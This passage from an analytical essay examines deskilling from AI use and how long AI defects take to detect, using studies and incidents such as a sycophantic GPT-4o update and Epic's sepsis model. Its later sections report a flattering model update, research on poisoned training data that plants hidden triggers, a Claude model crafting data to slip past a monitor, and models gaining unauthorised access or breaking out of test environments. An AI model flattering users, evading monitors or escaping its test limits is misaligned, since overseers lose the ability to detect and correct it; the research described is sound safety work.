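When the same doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was 2.9 percentage points higher than their rate without AI after the clinics adopted it, but 3.1 points lower than their rate before adoption, a difference small enough to be chance. If the doctors did lose skill, a clinic that looked only at the period after adoption could greatly overrate its AI, because it would be comparing the AI with people who had already come to depend on it.

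But both figures would also be lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas, and the patients did change. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that differences between the patients remain after the adjustment. Zhou also points out that nobody reported how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search most carefully. If the busier clinics hurried, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill.

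*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports another objection, that the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, again by about a fifth, and the study was too small to rule out chance. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous ones, as often as before, which is more reassuring, but these were so rare that the study could have missed a fairly large change.

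The fall was also uneven. The five women among the 19 doctors accounted for about two thirds of it, with their rate dropping from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the largest drops.

Even if the effect is real, it may not be bad for patients. In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call it "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other things, such as making sure the camera sees every fold of the bowel. That makes sense while the AI is available, but a clinic that withdraws it needs doctors who can spot growths without it. The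 letter therefore recommends regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Replying to their critics in the same exchange, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as generating a hypothesis.

### Colonoscopy in Norway

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations each time. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, and some are adenomas.)

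| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between individual doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found that this group's final result was almost exactly the same as its starting one. The experienced doctors hardly changed at any stage, but the margin of error for their final result includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss.

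The two studies' results differ even though Yuichi Mori worked on both. Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. When the Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations, they were still using AI on other days and may have got into the habit of waiting for it to mark the screen. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the picture when AI was on. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI and may have got back into the habit of searching for themselves.

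If that is right, a hospital could expect its doctors to recover after a withdrawal, but they might perform worse for the first few weeks. The Norwegian figures might not show a short dip because they average each doctor's results over the whole final stage.

A Japanese study counts against this explanation. Its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, for three years, and their unassisted detection did not decline. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), point out that the doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients when working without AI but only 0.7% when working with it, and suggest that AI may have distracted them with trivial growths. Okumura, who led the study, answers in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that there were only 47 such cancers, most of them too large for AI to make a difference. He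 thinks the patients probably differed in ways the study did not measure. That possibility also makes it hard to be sure that the doctors kept their skills.

The disagreement may have other causes. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from AI, and some may have ignored it, so they had little reason to become dependent on it. Pedersen and colleagues also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which AI is best at finding and which are perhaps the first that doctors would stop noticing. Some of the less experienced doctors had been doing the trial's hundreds of examinations for only a year or two, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final stage.

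*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that nobody has established how large or lasting such effects are. Of the nine studies it appraises, only the Polish one is on retained skill. With the Norwegian trial added, a large and lasting loss among experienced doctors looks unlikely after some months of AI use. Neither study shows what ten years of use would do. All the doctors had also learned to do colonoscopies before they used the AI, and even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100.

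### Failing to learn in the first place

People who are still learning may be more vulnerable, because AI can take over the practice they would have learned from. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes using an existing skill from forming a new one. Good work done with AI is not evidence of either, so researchers have to test people without AI to find out whether they are learning.

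*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had a chatbot that had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. The chatbot users also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% for the others, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

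Those gaps probably overstate the chatbot's effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only six of the 191 with the chatbot, so the group working alone lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers first screened everyone on problems they had to solve unaided. The chatbot group then solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%. The difference in how often the groups skipped problems could have been due to chance.

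How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. Those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. The two chatbot groups had done similarly well at the start, but they chose how to use the chatbot, and people who prefer hints may just be keener to learn.

The session lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for adults to forget how to do fractions. More likely, the people who worked alone were warmed up, while some of those who had used the chatbot had missed the practice or resented losing it. The experiment shows that taking AI away does immediate harm, but it provides little evidence about how long that harm lasts.

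Other trials tested people on material that was new to them. Fan summarises one by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students, those with access to GPT-4 did 48% better on mathematics practice but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice work by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam results.

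AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it under supervision. The people who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who asked the assistant for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their advantage once they could no longer use it.

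Margondai and colleagues cite earlier research on calculators as a reason to doubt that AI must weaken skills. Two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and the other of 54, found that calculators improved pupils' ability to do mathematics. But pupils using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, and AI can make that decision for them.

Few of these experiments measured lasting effects. Contractor and Reyes followed up after a week. The longest delay before testing in the trials Fan describes was 45 days, in a study of 120 students by Barcaui (2025). Students who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test than those who had studied in the traditional way. Six weeks is long enough to show that the students weren't just briefly out of practice, but the study didn't measure the effects of using a tool for years, as a nurse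 might.

The results give the hospital group a reason to examine how its sepsis tool works as well as how often nurses use it. An alert that identifies a deteriorating patient resembles a chatbot that gives the answer. The tool could instead ask the nurse for her judgement before it shows the alert, so she would still get some practice on every shift. This would take time and could be dangerous if it delayed treatment, so it might suit training shifts better than emergencies.

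Managers may also misjudge how well staff would work without AI if they go by work done with it. In an experiment on logic puzzles, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used the earlier results of 124 people, some of whom had used AI, to predict how well they would do alone. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for people who hadn't. People with cheap access to AI also improved less than people with none, but the evidence for this was weak. A hospital that planned its emergency rota using nurses' everyday results could make the same error and overrate the nurses who rely most on AI.

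### What pilots lose

Airlines have faced this problem for much longer. Pilots of modern airliners may steer by hand for only a few minutes of each flight. In 2014 the psychologists Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler published research on how automation affects them. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, pilots' manual control stayed largely intact. Automation did more harm to their ability to keep track of the situation, work out what had failed and decide what to do next. Their minds also wandered more.

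The usual remedy is practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended since 2013 that pilots do more manual flying. This is useful, but a pilot who steers by hand while the computer navigates is practising the skill that fades least. Practice has to include the decisions the machine normally makes. So when the hospital group rehearses switching off its sepsis tool, nurses should have to work out which patients are getting worse, not just take temperatures, which they probably still know how to do.

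Aviation also suggests that some loss of skill can be acceptable when a system rarely fails and people keep enough skill to handle the failures. Fatal accidents declined over the decades in which pilots came to rely on automation. Airlines can safely test in simulators whether pilots have kept enough skill.

### A model of skill and delegation

Could a gradual loss of skill turn into a trap? Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, published a mathematical model in March 2026 in which it does. They describe people by two quantities. H is how capable they are without AI, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work they delegate to it. The first equation gives the rate at which capability changes:

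dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part of the right-hand side describes learning. People learn at a rate set by α, and only from the share of the work they still do themselves, 1 − D. The factor H + ε makes learning faster when they already have some skill, and the factor 1 − H slows it as they approach mastery. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets somebody with no skill start learning. The second part describes forgetting, which happens at the rate β, in proportion to how much skill people have, H, and how much of the work they delegate, D.

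Park and colleagues mostly set α at 0.05 and β at 0.03. With these values, a nurse with a skill of 0.8 who delegates a tenth of her work gains about 0.007 per time step through practice and loses 0.002 through forgetting, so she improves. If she delegates half, she gains 0.004 and loses 0.012, so her skill declines. She breaks even when she delegates about a quarter of her work.

The second equation describes how much people delegate:

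dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when K is higher than H, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. The last term is social pressure, which grows with the average amount people delegate, D̄, and δ sets its strength. The factor D(1 − D) slows the change when people delegate almost nothing or almost everything.

The two equations form a feedback loop. As people delegate more, they lose skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate even more.

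Recovery from near zero is slow because the rate of learning depends on how much skill remains. Suppose a hospital removes its AI when nobody has any skill left. Skill grows by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per step at first, and about 25 times as fast once it reaches 0.5. Solving the equation gives about 92 steps to get from zero to half of full skill, while people who delegate everything lose half their skill in 23 steps.

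Park and colleagues make recovery sound much slower than that. Their supplement estimates that the same recovery takes about 2,000 steps, without accounting for how learning speeds up, and elsewhere they report a recovery time of 78. They also write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but the equation doesn't support this. If one step is a month, recovery from zero to half of full skill takes less than eight years. If one step is a year, it takes 92 years, but then a decade of complete delegation destroys only about a quarter of people's skill. Even eight years would be a dangerously long time for a hospital to lack nurses who can spot sepsis.

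Teaching would shorten recovery. When Park and colleagues raised ε to 0.25, to represent people who keep more of a foundation for relearning, recovery took 28 steps. They therefore recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. A single hospital could also hire teachers from elsewhere.

### The threshold and the 20% rule

To see what happens as AI improves, Park and colleagues repeatedly simulated 100 people over 200 steps at different values of K. People's average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They call the steepest point of this fall, near K = 0.85, a critical threshold. They estimate K by dividing an AI model's score on professional tests by an expert's, and by that measure GPT-4 reached the threshold in March 2023.

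They also simulated rules that make people do part of their work without AI, with K at 0.9.

| Work that people must do without AI | Skill they keep |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

In the model, a rule that people work without AI 20% of the time, or one day a week, preserved 92% more skill than no rule, but people still lost more than two thirds of full skill. They kept at least half only when they worked without AI for two days in five, which few employers would accept. If the model were right, an occasional rehearsed switch-off would do little to preserve a fallback, and a hospital would need something closer to having staff work without AI for part of every week, indefinitely.

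There are good reasons not to take these numbers literally. Park and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed the threshold in real people. The equations alone don't produce it either. Under them, people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2% of their work keep nearly all their skill at any K below 1. The simulation starts everyone at about 0.8 and adds random variation, which pushes some people past the point where their skill can recover. The threshold therefore depends on how skilled people are when AI arrives, and a regulator could not determine it by testing the AI alone.

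The evidence for the forgetting rate is also thin. Park and colleagues estimated it separately for four fields with the formula

β = −ln(1 − decline)/time

Each estimate comes from one measured decline. In colonoscopy, a decline of 21% over 12 weeks gives a β of 0.02 per week. The formula can reproduce any single decline exactly, so a perfect match is no evidence that skill fades along the curve the model predicts. The aviation figure is weaker still. Park and colleagues treat a report that 38% of pilots failed basic tests of awareness as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years, assuming that nearly all the pilots could once have passed.

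The colonoscopy estimate relies on the Polish study and assumes that the entire fall was due to forgetting, with none due to the change in patients. The Norwegian trial found no comparable loss. That result is compatible with the model's equations, which predict that people who had lost a fifth of their skill would soon recover after they stopped using AI, as the Norwegian doctors may have done. But the two studies leave the speed of forgetting very uncertain, so any prediction of when a hospital would be in trouble is very uncertain too.

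A larger data set, mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, gives the model some support. The model fits these scores closely with only three adjustable numbers when internet access is used as a stand-in for delegation. But many other things changed in schools over those years, and Park and colleagues accept that the fit can't establish a cause.

The most useful part of the model is probably its least surprising assumption, that people learn from the work they do and forget how to do work they stop doing. That assumption alone implies that withdrawing AI becomes more disruptive the longer people have used it, as well as the more of it they use. The precise threshold and the 20% figure are too speculative to write into a safety standard.

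### A shrinking supply of trainees

A profession can lose a skill without any of its members forgetting it. Suppose a health service has 1,000 nurses who can spot sepsis unaided, 40 of them retire each year, and every new nurse learns only to respond to alerts. After ten years, tests might show that the remaining 600 were as good as ever, but the service would have lost two fifths of the nurses who could spot sepsis unaided. The Polish doctors had been in medicine for nearly 28 years on average, so many of the most practised people in such a service could be close to retirement.

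Employers can speed this up by giving AI the simple work that beginners used to learn from. Fan cites several economists who model this problem, as well as early evidence that companies adopting AI hire fewer junior staff. Each company saves money by hiring experienced people trained elsewhere, but if every company does this, nobody trains the next generation.

The loss would be slow to show in the size of the workforce. If about 4% of programmers leave each year and new graduates normally replace them, a one-fifth fall in graduates would shrink the workforce by less than 1% a year. A change in what students learn could matter more. Fan describes an Anthropic report that classed about 47% of 574,740 conversations with students as instructions followed by an answer, with little further engagement. If most computing students did their coursework this way, universities could produce as many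 graduates as ever but too few who can maintain software unaided.

The closest thing to a measurement is a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform with built-in tests. After ChatGPT's release, students there spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones, as they would if many were copying answers. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots have no such tests, so, as Fan points out, they can see millions of conversations but not what their users can do alone. Experiments that test this seldom involve more than about a thousand people.

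A shortage would also be slow to fix. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2027 would graduate in 2031 and then need some years of experience before a hospital could trust them to take over its software in an emergency. Experienced programmers would have to supervise them during those years, so the hospital would need to start training new people while it still had experienced programmers to teach them.

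## Whether defects are found before dependence becomes deep

If a hospital group learns after six months that its sepsis tool is faulty, most of its nurses will remember working without it. If it takes ten years to find out, many of those nurses will have retired, and their replacements may never have checked patients on a night round. The case for a higher safety standard is therefore strongest where serious defects tend to be found late, after people have reorganized much of their work around the system.

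Detection lag is the time from when a defect enters use to when someone with the power to act recognises it. A nurse may suspect a fault long before anyone who can switch off the tool accepts that there is one, and the lag continues until someone with that power does.

### Detection lag and the pace of embedding

Suppose that dependence on a system doubles every d months, and that L months pass before anyone with the power to act recognises a defect. Dependence at discovery is then

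2^(L/d)

times what it was when the defect entered use. With a doubling time of six months, a lag of three days adds about 1%, and a lag of six weeks adds about 17%. A lag of two years multiplies dependence by 16.

A six-month doubling time is fast. Gallup's measurements of daily AI use at work imply a doubling time of about 18 months. At that rate, dependence would grow to about 2.5 times its starting level during a two-year lag. Daily use is only a rough measure of dependence, though, and growth will be much faster than average in some functions.

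A defect also goes on doing harm after its discovery, until people have finished withdrawing the system. Suppose that withdrawal would take one month at the starting level of dependence, and takes longer in proportion as dependence grows. Suppose too that harm is proportional to dependence, which falls steadily to zero during the withdrawal. If W is the time needed to withdraw, and one unit is the harm done in a month at the starting level, then

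harm before discovery = (d/ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1)

harm during withdrawal = ½ × W × 2^(L/d)

With a doubling time of six months, this gives the following figures.

| Detection lag | Dependence at discovery | Time to withdraw | Harm before discovery | Harm during withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.01 | 1 month | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 weeks | 1.17 | 1.2 months | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 year | 4 | 4 months | 26 | 8 |
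| 2 years | 16 | 16 months | 130 | 128 |

Every six months of delay in finding a defect doubles both the dependence and the time needed to undo it, so the harm during withdrawal quadruples. After a two-year delay, that harm is about as large as all the harm done before anyone knew about the defect.

The model is too simple. Dependence can't keep doubling, because eventually everyone who could use the system does, yet the model would multiply dependence by about a trillion over a lag of twenty years. Dependence also tends to grow in jumps. If a hospital group abolishes its night rounds on a particular date, a defect found the week before is far easier to deal with than one found the week after.

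The formula also gives only how much dependence has grown since the defect appeared. If a supplier introduces a fault in an update to a system that hospitals have used for years, dependence still grows by only 1% during a three-day lag, but it was already deep when the fault appeared.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

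OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the update before its release generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable trial.

Users exposed the problem within days, partly because there were so many of them. ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. They could also compare the new version with the one they had used earlier that week. Sycophancy was much older than the update, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while, but the company took two days to recognise the sudden increase.

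If GPT-4o had become just as flattering over the course of a year, users would not have had a recent, much less flattering version to compare it with. Their ratings might not have revealed the problem either, since user satisfaction is a poor test for a defect that users enjoy. OpenAI thinks that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

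### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic took weeks to deal with a less obvious problem. On 5 August 2025 it began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model, about 0.8% at first, to servers configured for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. Users complained early in the month, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% of requests in one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on its own platforms by 16 September, six weeks after the fault began.

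Engineers introduced two more faults on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and on 2 September Anthropic reversed the change that caused it. The other sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. They undid the removal for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

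Thai text in the middle of an English sentence was easier to recognise as a fault than a slightly worse answer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company's tests missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that would have helped them find the cause. Anthropic fixed the obvious fault in eight days and took a month to deploy a fix for the subtle one, which fits the idea that visible harm is fixed sooner. But the subtle fault also affected very few requests until the end of August, so visibility may not explain the whole difference.

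### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Wong, Otles and colleagues, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an area of 0.5, and a perfect model 1. Epic's model got 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

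According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the sepsis alert system missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, about two thirds, even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients.

These records came from ten months in 2018 and 2019, so the evidence existed about a year after the model's release. Most of the three-year lag was the time it took for someone to analyse such records and publish the result. Staff at the bedside could see the false alarms but were badly placed to notice missed cases, because a doctor who spots sepsis unaided has no particular reason to record that the software gave no alert.

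The supplier, Epic, had also defined sepsis differently from the researchers, using billing codes rather than clinical criteria. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were imprecise and not what mattered to patients. Results also varied by location, so a hospital could not safely rely on another hospital's result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original model produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

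Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found that it predicted sepsis better than the original at all four, with scores between 0.82 and 0.92. It still raised many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

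To catch that 60%, Michigan would have to respond to any score above 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta to any score above 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

This was the first outside test of the new version at several health systems, and it came more than three years after the release. By then 731 hospitals were using the model. The result was much better than in 2021, but hospitals had again adopted the model widely before they had this evidence.

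Withdrawal has been slower than detection. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released a better model, more than 100 organisations still used the original. The University of Michigan replaced it only in late 2024. Some hospitals may have tested the old model on their own patients and been satisfied with it. Still, publishing a defect evidently doesn't ensure that everyone who could act on it will.

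### The Post Office and Horizon

The longest lag here involves Horizon, a non-AI accounting system made by Fujitsu that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Software errors could make it look as though money was missing. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, make up the shortfall, and it prosecuted many who could not. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office had brought most of those cases itself.

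The victims saw the harm at once. Subpostmasters rang the helpline about shortfalls they could not explain, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having trouble. *Computer Weekly* published several of their stories in 2009. Forensic accountants hired by the Post Office reported in 2013 that defects had affected some branches' accounts, and the Post Office ended their work two years later. Also in 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose errors he knew about. The people already convicted did not learn of this advice until 2020.

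In December 2019, after 555 subpostmasters sued, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that errors in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's denials to saying that the earth is flat. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning most of the subpostmasters' remaining convictions. In 2025 a public inquiry found that people at both Fujitsu and the Post Office had known, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could produce false data.

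How much of the twenty years up to Fraser's ruling counts as detection lag is a matter of judgement. Someone who thinks the Post Office recognised the problem in 2013 would put the lag at fourteen years and count the rest as refusal to act. Either way, the people who could have ended the harm had reasons not to see it, because admitting the problem would have undermined the Post Office's prosecutions as well as its accounts.

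Horizon also left subpostmasters without a way to check its figures themselves. A subpostmaster who kept paper accounts could go back through the sums, but one who used Horizon needed records held by the Post Office and Fujitsu. Courts in England and Wales made this worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office was still using a later version of Horizon in 2025, after years of trying to replace it.

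### How long the hospital group might wait

These cases suggest that defects are found sooner when the harm is visible, when people have an independent standard to check the system against, and when someone who notices a problem can report it without being ignored or punished. The first two conditions are mostly absent for the hospital group's sepsis tool, which misses many cases in patients over eighty.

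When an eighty-six-year-old with several illnesses dies of sepsis, the death may look unremarkable. Nurses on night rounds would have caught some of the cases the tool missed, and a manager could have compared their findings with the tool's. When the group cut the rounds, it lost that comparison as well as its fallback. Newer nurses are also less likely to suspect the tool if they have never learned to spot sepsis without it. Dependence can therefore lengthen the lag before a defect is found, which is fixed in the simple model.

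Reporting is easier to fix. The group could let nurses report suspected misses to a safety team that had no part in buying the tool. It could also compare the tool's alerts with patients' final diagnoses every month, separately for each age group. Neither measure requires advances in AI research, and together they might have revealed the fault in a few months.

### AI defects that would be slow to show

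Even a careful monthly comparison could miss some AI defects that make the system misbehave only in rare circumstances. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can produce such a defect from data that looks harmless.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

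Surprisingly, adding clean data made the effect stronger. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on Michael's lists by default links the German mostly to the task of writing numbers, because those lists don't show whether it goes with the task or with the name. The ordinary lists involve the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Even with twenty times as many of Michael's lists and no ordinary ones, the model answered in German at most 4% of the time.

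Answering in German is harmless and easy to spot, but the same method also worked with worse behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, each with an instruction to cheat. When they mixed in clean examples, the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The rate didn't change under an ordinary instruction, so ordinary testing would have missed the increase.

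This is a problem for developers who check each batch of data separately, since a batch that is harmless alone can be harmful when combined with others. But the experiments used small models and triggers that the researchers had planted. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data closely, and unrelated data did not create the effect on its own. Nobody has shown that a widely used AI system has acquired a hidden defect in this way.

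Screening can also fail when somebody sets out to defeat it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model produce training data meant to make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor and faced only one of Anthropic's defences. The researchers never deployed the resulting models. The experiment shows that passing a screening is limited evidence of safety, but it does not measure how often harmful data gets through by accident.

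If a defect gets past these checks, developers rely on monitoring to catch it in use. A monitor, often another AI model, reviews an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested new models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. An earlier AISI report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, also includes auditing models before release and investigating incidents afterwards in oversight. If monitoring, auditing and investigation all became harder, more defects would reach users, and people would take longer to notice and explain them. AISI did not measure how long real defects stay hidden, so its findings give reason to expect longer delays but do not show how much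 longer.

Anthropic recently took seven months to find an incident even though it had a record of what happened. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to outside computers during a cybersecurity test that Anthropic wrongly believed had no internet connection. Anthropic reviewed its tests in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but its search missed the set of transcripts containing the January case.

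Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass. The review found no other cases as serious. Anthropic could find the incident late because it had kept the transcripts, but it might have taken even longer if it hadn't been preparing to show them to an outsider. A hospital that keeps no record of its AI's past outputs could not search them for earlier defects.

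Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, and lists this as one of the limitations of its analysis.

### Wide use finds rare faults faster

Supporters of iterative deployment can answer that wide use is especially good at exposing rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in N uses, people need to use the system about 3N times. If the sepsis tool fails badly in one assessment out of 100,000, they would need about 300,000 assessments. A ward that assesses 30 patients a day would take about 27 years to reach that number, while a thousand hospitals that each assess 300 patients a day would reach it in one day.

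OpenAI says real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss, and Anthropic says users' reports helped it isolate faults in Claude. OpenAI's trial of a GPT-4o update missed what the public found in a weekend, either because the trial had too few users or because OpenAI asked them the wrong questions.

However, people can see a fault without recognising it. Each of the thousand hospitals would meet this failure about once a year and could easily put it down to bad luck. Somebody who collected their reports would see about a thousand similar failures a year. If nobody collected the reports, wide use would mostly produce more victims. Horizon was used in thousands of branches, and for years many subpostmasters thought they were the only ones with a problem.

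Hospitals can also use a tool widely without depending on it deeply, as long as they keep their old procedures running. They would learn more if they used several different tools, because they would notice if one missed far more patients over eighty than the others did. If every hospital used the same tool, they could mistake that fault for the normal difficulty of diagnosing old people.

### What data would settle the matter

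A few well-known cases cannot show how long defects in AI usually stay hidden. Journalists and researchers write about unusual failures, and they can only write about defects that someone has found. For example, a list made in late 2026 of defects introduced in 2025 will omit every defect that takes more than two years to find. Known cases therefore make detection look faster than it is.

A useful register would record four dates for each serious defect: when it entered use, when someone first complained, when someone with the power to act accepted that it was real, and when the last user stopped relying on the faulty version. It would also record how many organisations used the system at each stage and whether they still had a working fallback. ECRI's new error-reporting network for medical AI could supply some of this information for hospitals. Regulators would have to require similar reports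 elsewhere, because companies have little reason to publish defects their customers haven't noticed.

Researchers can estimate how many defects are still missing by having two teams search the same system independently. If one team finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two teams have found 25 different defects between them, and an estimated five remain. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same defects, which is likely for hidden triggers. Developers could also plant harmless faults in a test copy of a system and time how long its usual monitors and users take to report them.

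The results would then need to be compared with how quickly dependence grows in the same field. Suppose that dependence on hospital AI doubles every year. If nearly all serious defects surfaced within three months, dependence would grow by less than a fifth before discovery, and slow detection would add little to the case for a stricter standard. But if one in ten serious defects took more than two years to surface, dependence would have more than quadrupled before they were found. A regulator would have good reason to ask for much stronger evidence before a hospital gave up its night rounds.

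## What waiting costs, and who bears it

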